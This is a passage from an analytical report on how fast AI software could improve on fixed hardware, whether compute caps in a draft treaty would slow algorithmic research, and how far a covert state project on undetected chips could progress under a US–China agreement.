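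Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, tried to estimate both whether the jump would happen and how large it would be. Their simulation drew repeatedly from plausible ranges for r, for the initial speed-up from automation, and for the distance between the first automated researchers and the limits of software. They guess there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years.

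Their "years" of progress include the growth in compute that normally accompanies better software. If leading developers use about four times as much training compute each year and software improves threefold, three years of progress is about a 1,700-fold gain. On fixed hardware, all of that gain would have to come from software. The least certain input is the distance to the limits, which was estimated by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, which would make very large jumps more likely.

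The newest estimate of r, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is 1.07, almost exactly at the dividing line. During steady progress, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies, used as the measure of research effort, grew about 2.4-fold. At an r of 1.07, each doubling takes only about 4 per cent less time than the one before.

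Tadepalli's efficiency figure gives most weight to the cost of running a model of fixed ability, since that cost determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. The figure comes from the falling prices of a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025. The staff figures start in late 2022, so the two rates cover different periods. Plausible values for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year.

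Tadepalli adds a condition that the simple model leaves out. Research consists of many tasks that depend on each other, so a project with unlimited AI labour is still held up by the tasks that only people can do. An explosion therefore requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, as well as become cheaper to run. Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes over with a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. It doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025, and on Tadepalli's assumptions AI takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work with each doubling.

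In a simulation over the uncertain inputs, AI takes over tasks quickly enough in 85 per cent of cases, efficiency grows quickly enough in 56 per cent, and both happen in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the last figure is a share of simulated cases, drawn from ranges that span the published evidence, and not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the slower of the two in 80 per cent of cases, so that result is more robust. The time-horizon step is less certain because it assumes that 96 test tasks represent AI research and that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon.

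Tadepalli sets the new figure beside earlier ones, including an estimate from chess programs by Erdil and colleagues and two by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
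| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields, adjusted for fixed hardware | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only one of the six ranges lies wholly above 1, and it comes from a period of fast growth in compute.

### Whether experiments would run out of chips

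AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them. Tadepalli's model leaves out this constraint, and the paper calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers' labour. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for scarce compute, and the test for accelerating growth is again whether r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

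One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, is based on how companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that responds by buying far more compute per researcher shows that it can replace researchers with compute. With 27 yearly observations of companies from 2014 to 2024, this method gave a σ of 2.58, which means compute would not be a bottleneck.

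Whitfill and Wu then measured compute as the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so much that each such experiment had become more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each FLOP was cheaper. With this measure, the estimated σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

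Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's spending on it was a third of its spending on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company and year. For the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they concede that the result could be badly wrong. In the first estimate, calculating the price of compute another way lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the dividing line.

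The two models differ on whether researchers would have to test ideas at close to full size. Eth and Davidson think they often would not. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and work on prompting and tools, which need little compute. As algorithms improve, experiments of a given kind need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them.

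Whitfill and Wu's second model addresses two of these points. Better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, so if an experiment has to keep up with them, the number of chips it needs does not fall. Testing at a thousandth of full size lets researchers run a thousand times as many experiments, but that is a one-time gain. To escape the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests.

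An agreement would change this calculation, because it would stop the largest models from growing. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP but left the chips in place, a developer that had been training at 10^26 could run a hundred times as many full-size experiments. On the more pessimistic model, research effort would still have a ceiling, but the ceiling would be higher.

Training time is a further obstacle. The largest runs take months, and an AI that does research cannot pass its improvements on to a successor until the successor has been trained. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, a developer could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. But their reply is much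 weaker if every later run must still be large and slow.

### Signs of a speed-up by 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. Their model adds up the effects of every path by which better algorithms affect later progress. For example, early discoveries can make later ones easier or harder, and better algorithms produce more capable models that then help with research.

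Cunningham and colleagues measured ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, they calculated that the gain per point had been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, systems that write and run software with little supervision. They call this a back-of-the-envelope result and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because the gain per point has been rising. The calculation also relies on engineers judging their own productivity, which is hard to do well.

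Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own research the same month, reporting no sustained twofold speed-up. It also published an index that sorts its model research into 378 kinds of task and weights each by the staff time it takes. By this measure, its Claude models led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, which outsiders cannot check. Models can also lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the whole much if people are still responsible for the slowest parts.

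Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives more dramatic figures. It reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives a model code that trains an AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Its models achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold one in April 2026.

The test has a clear goal and a score that a model can check as it works, whereas deciding which research is worth doing has neither. The speed-up is also measured against the code that the model receives, and developers have already spent years making their own training code efficient. Whitfill and Wu mention a smaller gain in real use from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms. In 2025, it found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 per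 cent. AlphaEvolve is older than the models that achieved the 52-fold result, so the gap between the two figures overstates the difference between tests and practice, but it suggests that a large gain on a test may lead to only slightly faster training.

Some evidence comes from less clearly defined work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The experiment covered only one problem and compared the models with only two people, and the models again had a measurable result to aim for.

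Any such effect is still hard to see in the overall pace of progress. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarks show its Mythos models starting a steeper trend, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests had found no recent speed-up. AI could still be contributing even if the trend is steady. Leading companies have been more than doubling their staff each year while efficiency has grown at a roughly similar rate, so some of the help from AI may be making up for the growing difficulty of the work.

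### Yearly gains on a fixed stock of chips

The model can turn these estimates into the figure that matters to an agreement, which is how much efficiency could rise in a year with C held constant. Let T be the time the first doubling takes. If λ is 1, efficiency after a time t has grown by a factor of

[1 + (2^m − 1) × t/T]^(1/m), where m = 1/r − 1

When r is exactly 1, the factor is 2^(t/T). The table gives the gain after twelve months for values of r in Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, and for Tadepalli's central estimate. Six months for the first doubling is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the pace in 2025, and one or two months is their guess for the pace after full automation.

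| r | First doubling takes 6 months | First doubling takes 2 months | First doubling takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3× | 7× | 13× |
| 0.7 | 3.4× | 14× | 46× |
| 1 | 4× | 64× | 4,100× |
| 1.07 | 4.1× | 113× | 110,000× |
| 2 | 5.8× | no limit after 7 months | no limit after 3.4 months |

Physical limits, training time and the supply of experiments would all slow progress well before efficiency had grown 110,000-fold, so the largest numbers are not forecasts. The table also uses one figure both for gains in the efficiency of running AI, which speed up the loop, and for gains in the efficiency of training it, which weaken a treaty's threshold. Eth and Davidson assume both improve at about the same rate, but automated researchers might find one easier to improve than the other.

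At the 2025 pace, r makes little difference to the first-year gain, which is between 3× and 6×. Once automation has shortened the first doubling to a month or two, the first-year gain is between 7× and 46× if r is well below 1, and at least 64× if r is 1 or more. An agreement that lasts several years has to allow for the whole range, because the evidence doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1, and the first doubling could shorten while the agreement is in force.

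If efficiency doubled every month, a threshold lowered in an emergency under MIRI's draft would allow twice as much effective compute by the time the Council had to vote on it thirty days later. With r at 1, the draft's hundredfold gap between the ban and the monitoring threshold would close in thirteen months if efficiency doubled every two months, and in less than seven if it doubled every month.

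## Would limits on compute also slow algorithmic research?

These projections assume that researchers would find better methods just as quickly under an agreement that limits their compute. But researchers test ideas by training models, so a cap on compute might stop them from discovering a better method. A cap might also make a discovery less useful, because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In either case, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly, and an agreement's compute threshold would remain a useful limit on capability for longer.

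A cap on compute could make an algorithmic discovery less useful without preventing it. The inventors of the transformer used less compute in all their published experiments than one H100 can provide in half a day, so a cap could hardly have prevented that discovery. But the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced seems to grow with the size of the training run, so a cap could have made the discovery much less useful.

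### What it costs to discover a better method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or their direct predecessors. Barnett, who works at MIRI, chose these models because their developers had described the training in detail. For each improvement, he estimated the total FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. For the transformer, he estimated a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine whose eight chips were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

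Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or under a hardware limit equal to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

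The compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty are looser than either of these caps. In Barnett's catalogue, 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold, and none took as much as 10^24. The draft also applies its limits to single runs, while most of Barnett's totals cover many runs. He found hardware figures for 23 innovations, and 15 of those needed no more than 16 H100s, the largest cluster that developers would not have to declare under the draft. The other eight are techniques for training very large models, mostly by spreading the work over many chips, and a developer under a cap would have less use for them. The draft's compute limits would therefore have stopped little of this research.

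Nine innovations took almost no FLOP. Nearly all of them do the same arithmetic faster or with less memory, so the researchers did not have to train a whole model to show that the result was as good. But some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing one method for dividing a model among chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A limit on chips would restrict such work, unlike a limit on total FLOP.

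The innovations that a tight cap would have allowed are mostly the older ones. Seven of the eight from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP each. Excluding innovations that used almost no compute, the FLOP behind each one grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips do not explain the trend. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level, 10 to 100 times below the compute behind the leading models of 2025, might slow progress.

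The trend may reflect more how much compute researchers had than how much they needed. Projects with more hardware also used more FLOP, and the leading laboratories had plenty of compute. With less, researchers would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods that suit small systems.

The most serious gap in the catalogue is that published papers mostly describe the experiments that worked. Researchers may have spent far more compute on failures and early trials. Barnett's totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, though more efficient researchers might have needed less. If unreported work made every total ten times larger, half of the 36 innovations would still fall under 10^22 FLOP. If it made them a hundred times larger, 14 would, including the nine that took almost no compute. The finding that many innovations took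 little compute would therefore hold even after a large correction.

Other gaps are harder to correct. Many of the papers do not include the later experiments that confirmed a method in large models, and leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their methods secret. The catalogue also gives every innovation equal weight, whether it doubled efficiency or raised it by a few per cent.

### Why the gain depends on the size of the run

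A method's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that this gain is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

Ho and colleagues estimated that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Starting from this estimate, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years and found a combined gain of only 7.9×. They then added published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. This raised the total to about 76×, still nearly 300 times smaller than the estimate by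 Ho and colleagues.

They suspected that the missing gains came from scale-dependent algorithms, whose advantage grows with compute. To check, they compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design that it replaced. An LSTM reads text one word after another, so it is hard to divide the work among many processors. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once. For each design, the researchers trained models of many sizes and fitted a formula for the lowest prediction error L that C FLOP could achieve:

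L = 1.9 + a / C^α

The 1.9 is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a is a constant for each design. The exponent α, which determines how fast the error falls as compute grows, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C FLOP. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows as C^0.39, so it rises about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

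The 7.9× gain applies to transformers trained with about 10^15 FLOP. Extending the same curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, gives a gain of 3,360×. The change of design accounts for 352×. Another 3.7× comes from the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that extra compute should be divided roughly evenly between a larger model and more data. The previous rule put most of it into larger models. The other changes they tested contribute 2.6× at any scale. In logarithmic terms, the change of design and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total.

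These numbers come from a revised version of the paper. Forethought's comparison of a 21,400-fold gain with a 155-fold one uses the first version, which covers different years, so its totals are not directly comparable with these. In both versions, most of the progress disappears when runs stay small.

Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate of progress depend on the baseline. If developers adopted mixture of experts and then changed only the size of their runs, their methods would appear to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but would remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A single figure for algorithmic efficiency, the A in E = C × A, does not show this difference. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses effective compute despite this limitation, partly because leading laboratories also plan with it.

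The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. The largest test runs used around 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 estimate extrapolates to runs about a hundred thousand times larger. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25 per cent in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The researchers also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, while transformers had benefited from years of tuning, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

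### Tests on individual methods

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in smaller innovations. They trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, for 50,000 steps per run, adding one method at a time. They calculated each gain by comparing how many steps the model needed to reach the same error with and without the method.

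| Method | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Multi-query attention and sparse attention both reduce the computing resources needed for attention, the step in which a transformer relates each word to the others. In the test, they made the smaller model clearly worse and the larger one slightly worse. The test does not measure their main benefits, since multi-query attention mainly speeds up inference and sparse attention mainly lets a model handle very long texts. But a researcher who could train only small models and looked only at training efficiency would have rejected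 both.

The other methods did not hurt at either model size, and two of them helped a good deal. Sanderson and colleagues call these methods compute-independent and conclude that AI could keep improving even if the world's compute were frozen. However, the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show where that trend leads. Forethought mentions a similar case, a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps small runs but becomes counterproductive with enough compute. A cap on compute would not reduce the value of methods like that.

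Josephson (2025), a member of the team, goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimating that compute-dependent methods produced perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain. He infers that a software-only intelligence explosion would be difficult, because researchers need a lot of compute to find and confirm the most valuable methods. Davidson again objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can now afford frontier runs.

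Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal a gain that depends on scale. If he is right, the draft treaty would cover many of these experiments. Forty H100s can do about 10^23 FLOP in a month, so a run of that size would need approval and have to take place at a declared site.

### The cheapest discovery had the largest payoff

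Barnett's costs and the estimates of gain can be set side by side for a few methods.

| Method | FLOP in the original experiments | Estimated gain in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 352× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Rotary position embeddings | 10^20 | 1.4× to 1.9× |
| SwiGLU, a change to the network's basic units | 6 × 10^20 | 1.2× |
| Chinchilla rule | 10^23 | 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
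| Mixture of experts (DeepSeek's version) | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2× to 20×, depending on the study |

The transformer gave by far the largest gain and was among the advances that took the least compute to find. Its advantage was already obvious in the original paper's translation tests, from which Sanderson and colleagues calculate that it did as well as its best rivals with between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the compute. The Chinchilla rule, by contrast, makes almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP, and its developers used about 10^23 FLOP to establish it. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the discovery of the transformer but not of the Chinchilla rule.

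This record cannot show how many good methods researchers have missed. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms may perform worse than existing ones in small runs but better in large ones. Nobody would adopt such an algorithm without testing it at scale, so a catalogue of successes would omit any that were never tested that way. A cap on compute would make these algorithms harder to discover, but nobody knows how many exist.

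### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek developed its V3 model under American export controls, so people often cite it as evidence that developers can make up for scarce chips with better algorithms. The final training run took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about eleven times as many. Sanderson and colleagues warn that the comparison involves different chips and many different methods, and that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

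The comparison is good evidence that algorithms can replace a lot of compute, but it provides little evidence about research under a strict cap. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in MIRI's draft. Five of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue are DeepSeek's own, and their published experiments add up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under a fifth of the final run. According to Josephson, the most important methods in V3 work best at scale. DeepSeek had much less compute than its American rivals but far more than a developer would have under the draft. Its chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

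### Frozen compute and growing compute

Scale dependence has opposite implications for an agreement that stops training runs from growing and one that lets them grow.

MIRI's draft uses the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability to argue for restricting research. Forethought points out that much of this fall came from training runs getting larger. If runs stop growing, a compute threshold should weaken more slowly than the historical record suggests, and an agreement would have less need to ban research.

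The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress. Excluding the switch to the transformer, which happened only once, their small-scale figures imply an efficiency gain of 13× to 26× from 2017 to 2023. The range depends on how they measure improvements within the transformer, and both ends include a factor of about 10 from published estimates for data, tokenization and mixture of experts. At the resulting pace of 1.5× to 1.7× a year, a capped developer would need eight to eleven years to close a hundredfold gap, compared with 4.2 years at 3× a year.

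Eleven years is probably too optimistic. The measurements cover only prediction error and come from runs about a billionth of the size of the draft's 10^24 FLOP cap. The calculation counts mixture of experts as a 2× gain, but two studies that Forethought cites put the gain at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20. A developer below the cap could use all of that gain. Scher's catch-up estimates, with a median of 16× a year, also suggest faster progress. They come from full-size models and include gains from better data, further training after pre-training and help from stronger models, all of which would still be available to a developer whose runs could not grow.

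The cap would have more effect on methods that nobody has discovered yet. Forethought describes algorithms as coming in pools, each of which becomes worth exploring once runs reach a certain size. If runs stopped at 10^24 FLOP, researchers who complied would have little chance of noticing methods that help only at 10^27, and no way to use them. The cap would therefore do more to keep developers from advancing the frontier than from catching up with it.

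If compute keeps growing, scale dependence makes algorithms harder to suppress. Forethought discusses *AI 2040*, a proposal under which the largest runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while governments slowed algorithmic progress. Larger runs would open new pools of algorithmic improvements and make the methods in them easier to recognise. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would then beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly overlook it. The reward for breaking restrictions on research would grow as the runs did.

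### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pre-training, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Gundlach and colleagues, whose study stops in 2023, cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, but made inference much more expensive.

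Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but says the evidence is not conclusive. A model has to succeed some of the time before there is anything to reinforce, and several papers report that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. This would be hard to do because much of the benefit seems to appear on problems unlike those used in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it there. Reinforcement learning also comes last, so its results depend on every choice the developer made in earlier stages.

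Even if reinforcement learning depends on scale, a cap might not give the same protection as in pre-training. The scale that matters could be the size of the starting model, and the draft treaty leaves existing models in use, so a developer could start from a large open model instead of training one. The draft's separate limit on post-training would then matter more than its ban on large training runs.

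Barnett suggests that post-training experiments may need much less compute than pre-training experiments, because post-training runs have usually been smaller. He adds that this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Josephson expects post-training research to involve many experiments, often on smaller models. Limiting researchers' total compute would slow that kind of research more than limiting the size of each run, which would have little effect.

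## How far could a covert project get on chips that inspectors missed?

A cap on compute slows research only on chips that inspectors know about. A covert project, which develops AI on chips that inspectors have not located, could train models as large and run as many experiments as its hardware allows. How far it could get depends on how many chips inspectors miss, how fast its methods improve and how long it stays hidden.

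The most detailed public estimates come from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to monitor each other's AI development and postpone superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this agreement Plan A.

### How inspectors would find the chips

Inspectors would start with production and sales records. Because so few companies make advanced AI chips, these records give a total that later counts should match. Inspectors would then compare the number of chips each buyer received with the number they find at its sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, describes how journalists made this comparison for a cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites came to about 86,000, which leaves some 50,000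 unaccounted for. The comparison doesn't show where those chips are, and nobody has proved in court that smugglers took them.

Satellite images can confirm that declared data centres exist and help find undeclared ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what analysts look for: a very large building with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with big circular fans. A warehouse may be just as large, but it usually has lorries and loading bays and none of the electrical equipment. Images taken months apart also show how fast a site is growing. The study compared images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with public announcements and found inconsistencies.

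The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number, type or power use of the chips in a building. The Federation's study acknowledges this limit and covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings and lack the features that analysts look for.

Electricity use makes a large stock of chips harder to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need about 350 megawatts before cooling. One site that size would be well within the range the Federation studied. Keeping every site below 50 megawatts would take at least seven sites, each with its own staff and power supply. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so a project that had them would need fewer sites.

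### How many chips would stay hidden

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report, in a summary of a podcast about the plan, that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. The 98.5 per cent estimate therefore depends mostly on chips staying concentrated, and much less on how well inspectors search.

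Estimating the remainder is harder, because the missing chips left no clear record. Smuggling provides some evidence. Epoch AI found public allegations that smugglers had diverted chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. To estimate the total, its researchers had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their median guess was 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. Dividing 300,000 by these rates gives a total equivalent to 3 million H100s if 10 per cent of smuggling comes to light, and 375,000 if 80 per cent does.

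Epoch AI also estimated the total from the Chinese side, using the number of sellers and the size of their deals. The two methods combined gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3 per cent of the world's stock, twice the share that AI Futures Project expects to remain untraced.

The smuggling figure probably overstates how many chips a treaty would miss. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so many buyers may have put them in ordinary data centres, which China could declare. A treaty would also place auditors in the factories and require both governments to cooperate. But a state that planned to cheat could be more capable than commercial smugglers. HotNews.ro's *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times report, describes a secret campaign by China's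 intelligence service to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips.

Discussions of Plan A use several figures for the hidden stock. In the branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project, AI Futures Project assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. A reader of the plan quoted a median of 1.5 million, citing an underlying estimate that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents if the world has 200 million.

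Both 500,000 and 1.5 million are inside that range. One of the plan's authors replied that the higher figure was "before accounting for detection". The reader did not see how this fitted with an estimate that already assumed no unambiguous evidence. Possibly, 1.5 million is the amount a state could divert without being caught outright, and 500,000 is the amount a project might still have after American intelligence had followed up its suspicions. The authors' replies do not confirm this, so it is safer to treat the figures as two points in a wide range.

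| Hidden stock, in H100-equivalents | Basis | Share of 200 million | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Scenario's covert branch | 0.25% | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 1.5 million | Quoted median | 0.75% | 11 minutes | 19 hours |
| 3 million | All the chips that a 98.5% search would miss | 1.5% | 6 minutes | 9 hours |

A hidden stock in China would be a larger share of China's chips than of the world's, so the world share could make the search there look more complete than it was. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share held when the world total reached 200 million H100-equivalents, China would have about 18 million. A hidden stock of 500,000 would then be nearly 3 per cent of China's chips, and 1.5 million would be about 8 per cent. Astral Codex Ten writes that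 the United States could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, but on these assumptions either hidden stock would bring the monitored share below that.

The times in the table assume that every chip runs at full speed. Real training is slower, especially if the chips are spread across several sites with slow connections between them. Even at a third of full speed, 500,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in a week. MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would therefore not stop a covert project of this size. Inspectors would have almost no chance of catching such a run in progress, so they would have to find the chips before it started.

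### What better software adds

Only the visible chips used for AI research would compete with the covert project. In the scenario, these are about half of the visible chips, or 100 million, which is 200 times the hidden 500,000. If the covert project's methods became 200 times as efficient, its chips could do as much research computing as all the visible developers could when the agreement began. The calculation is the same as for a capped developer closing a hundredfold gap, with R, the ratio of visible research chips to hidden chips, in place of 100.

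| Yearly software gain | 500,000 hidden (R = 200) | 1.5 million hidden (R = 67) | 3 million hidden (R = 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 13.1 years | 10.4 years | 8.6 years |
| 3× | 4.8 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 10× | 2.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 16× | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |

Misjudging the rate of software progress matters more here than misjudging the chip count. If inspectors missed six times as many chips as they thought, the wait would be about a third shorter. If software improved 10× a year instead of the 3× they expected, the wait would be less than half as long.

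The rates come from very different circumstances. The lowest is close to what Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments imply for developers whose runs cannot grow. The highest is Scher's median for developers repeating others' work, often with help from stronger models. A covert project would have some of that help, since it could use any published method and any open model, but it would have only a two-hundredth of the visible research compute to make its own discoveries.

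Better software would also make ordinary computers more useful to a covert project. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. No government could enlist that many devices in secret. If training became 100 times as efficient, a model of the same ability would need only 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of them. The project would still be enormous and conspicuous. The largest successful training run on widely scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

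### Catching up and overtaking

A covert project that matched what the visible developers could do at signing would still be behind them if they had kept improving. If every discovery leaks, both sides use the same methods, and the hidden stock of chips remains 200 times smaller than the visible research stock however good those methods become. If the visible research stock doubles every year while the hidden stock stays the same size, the gap grows to 6,400-fold after five years.

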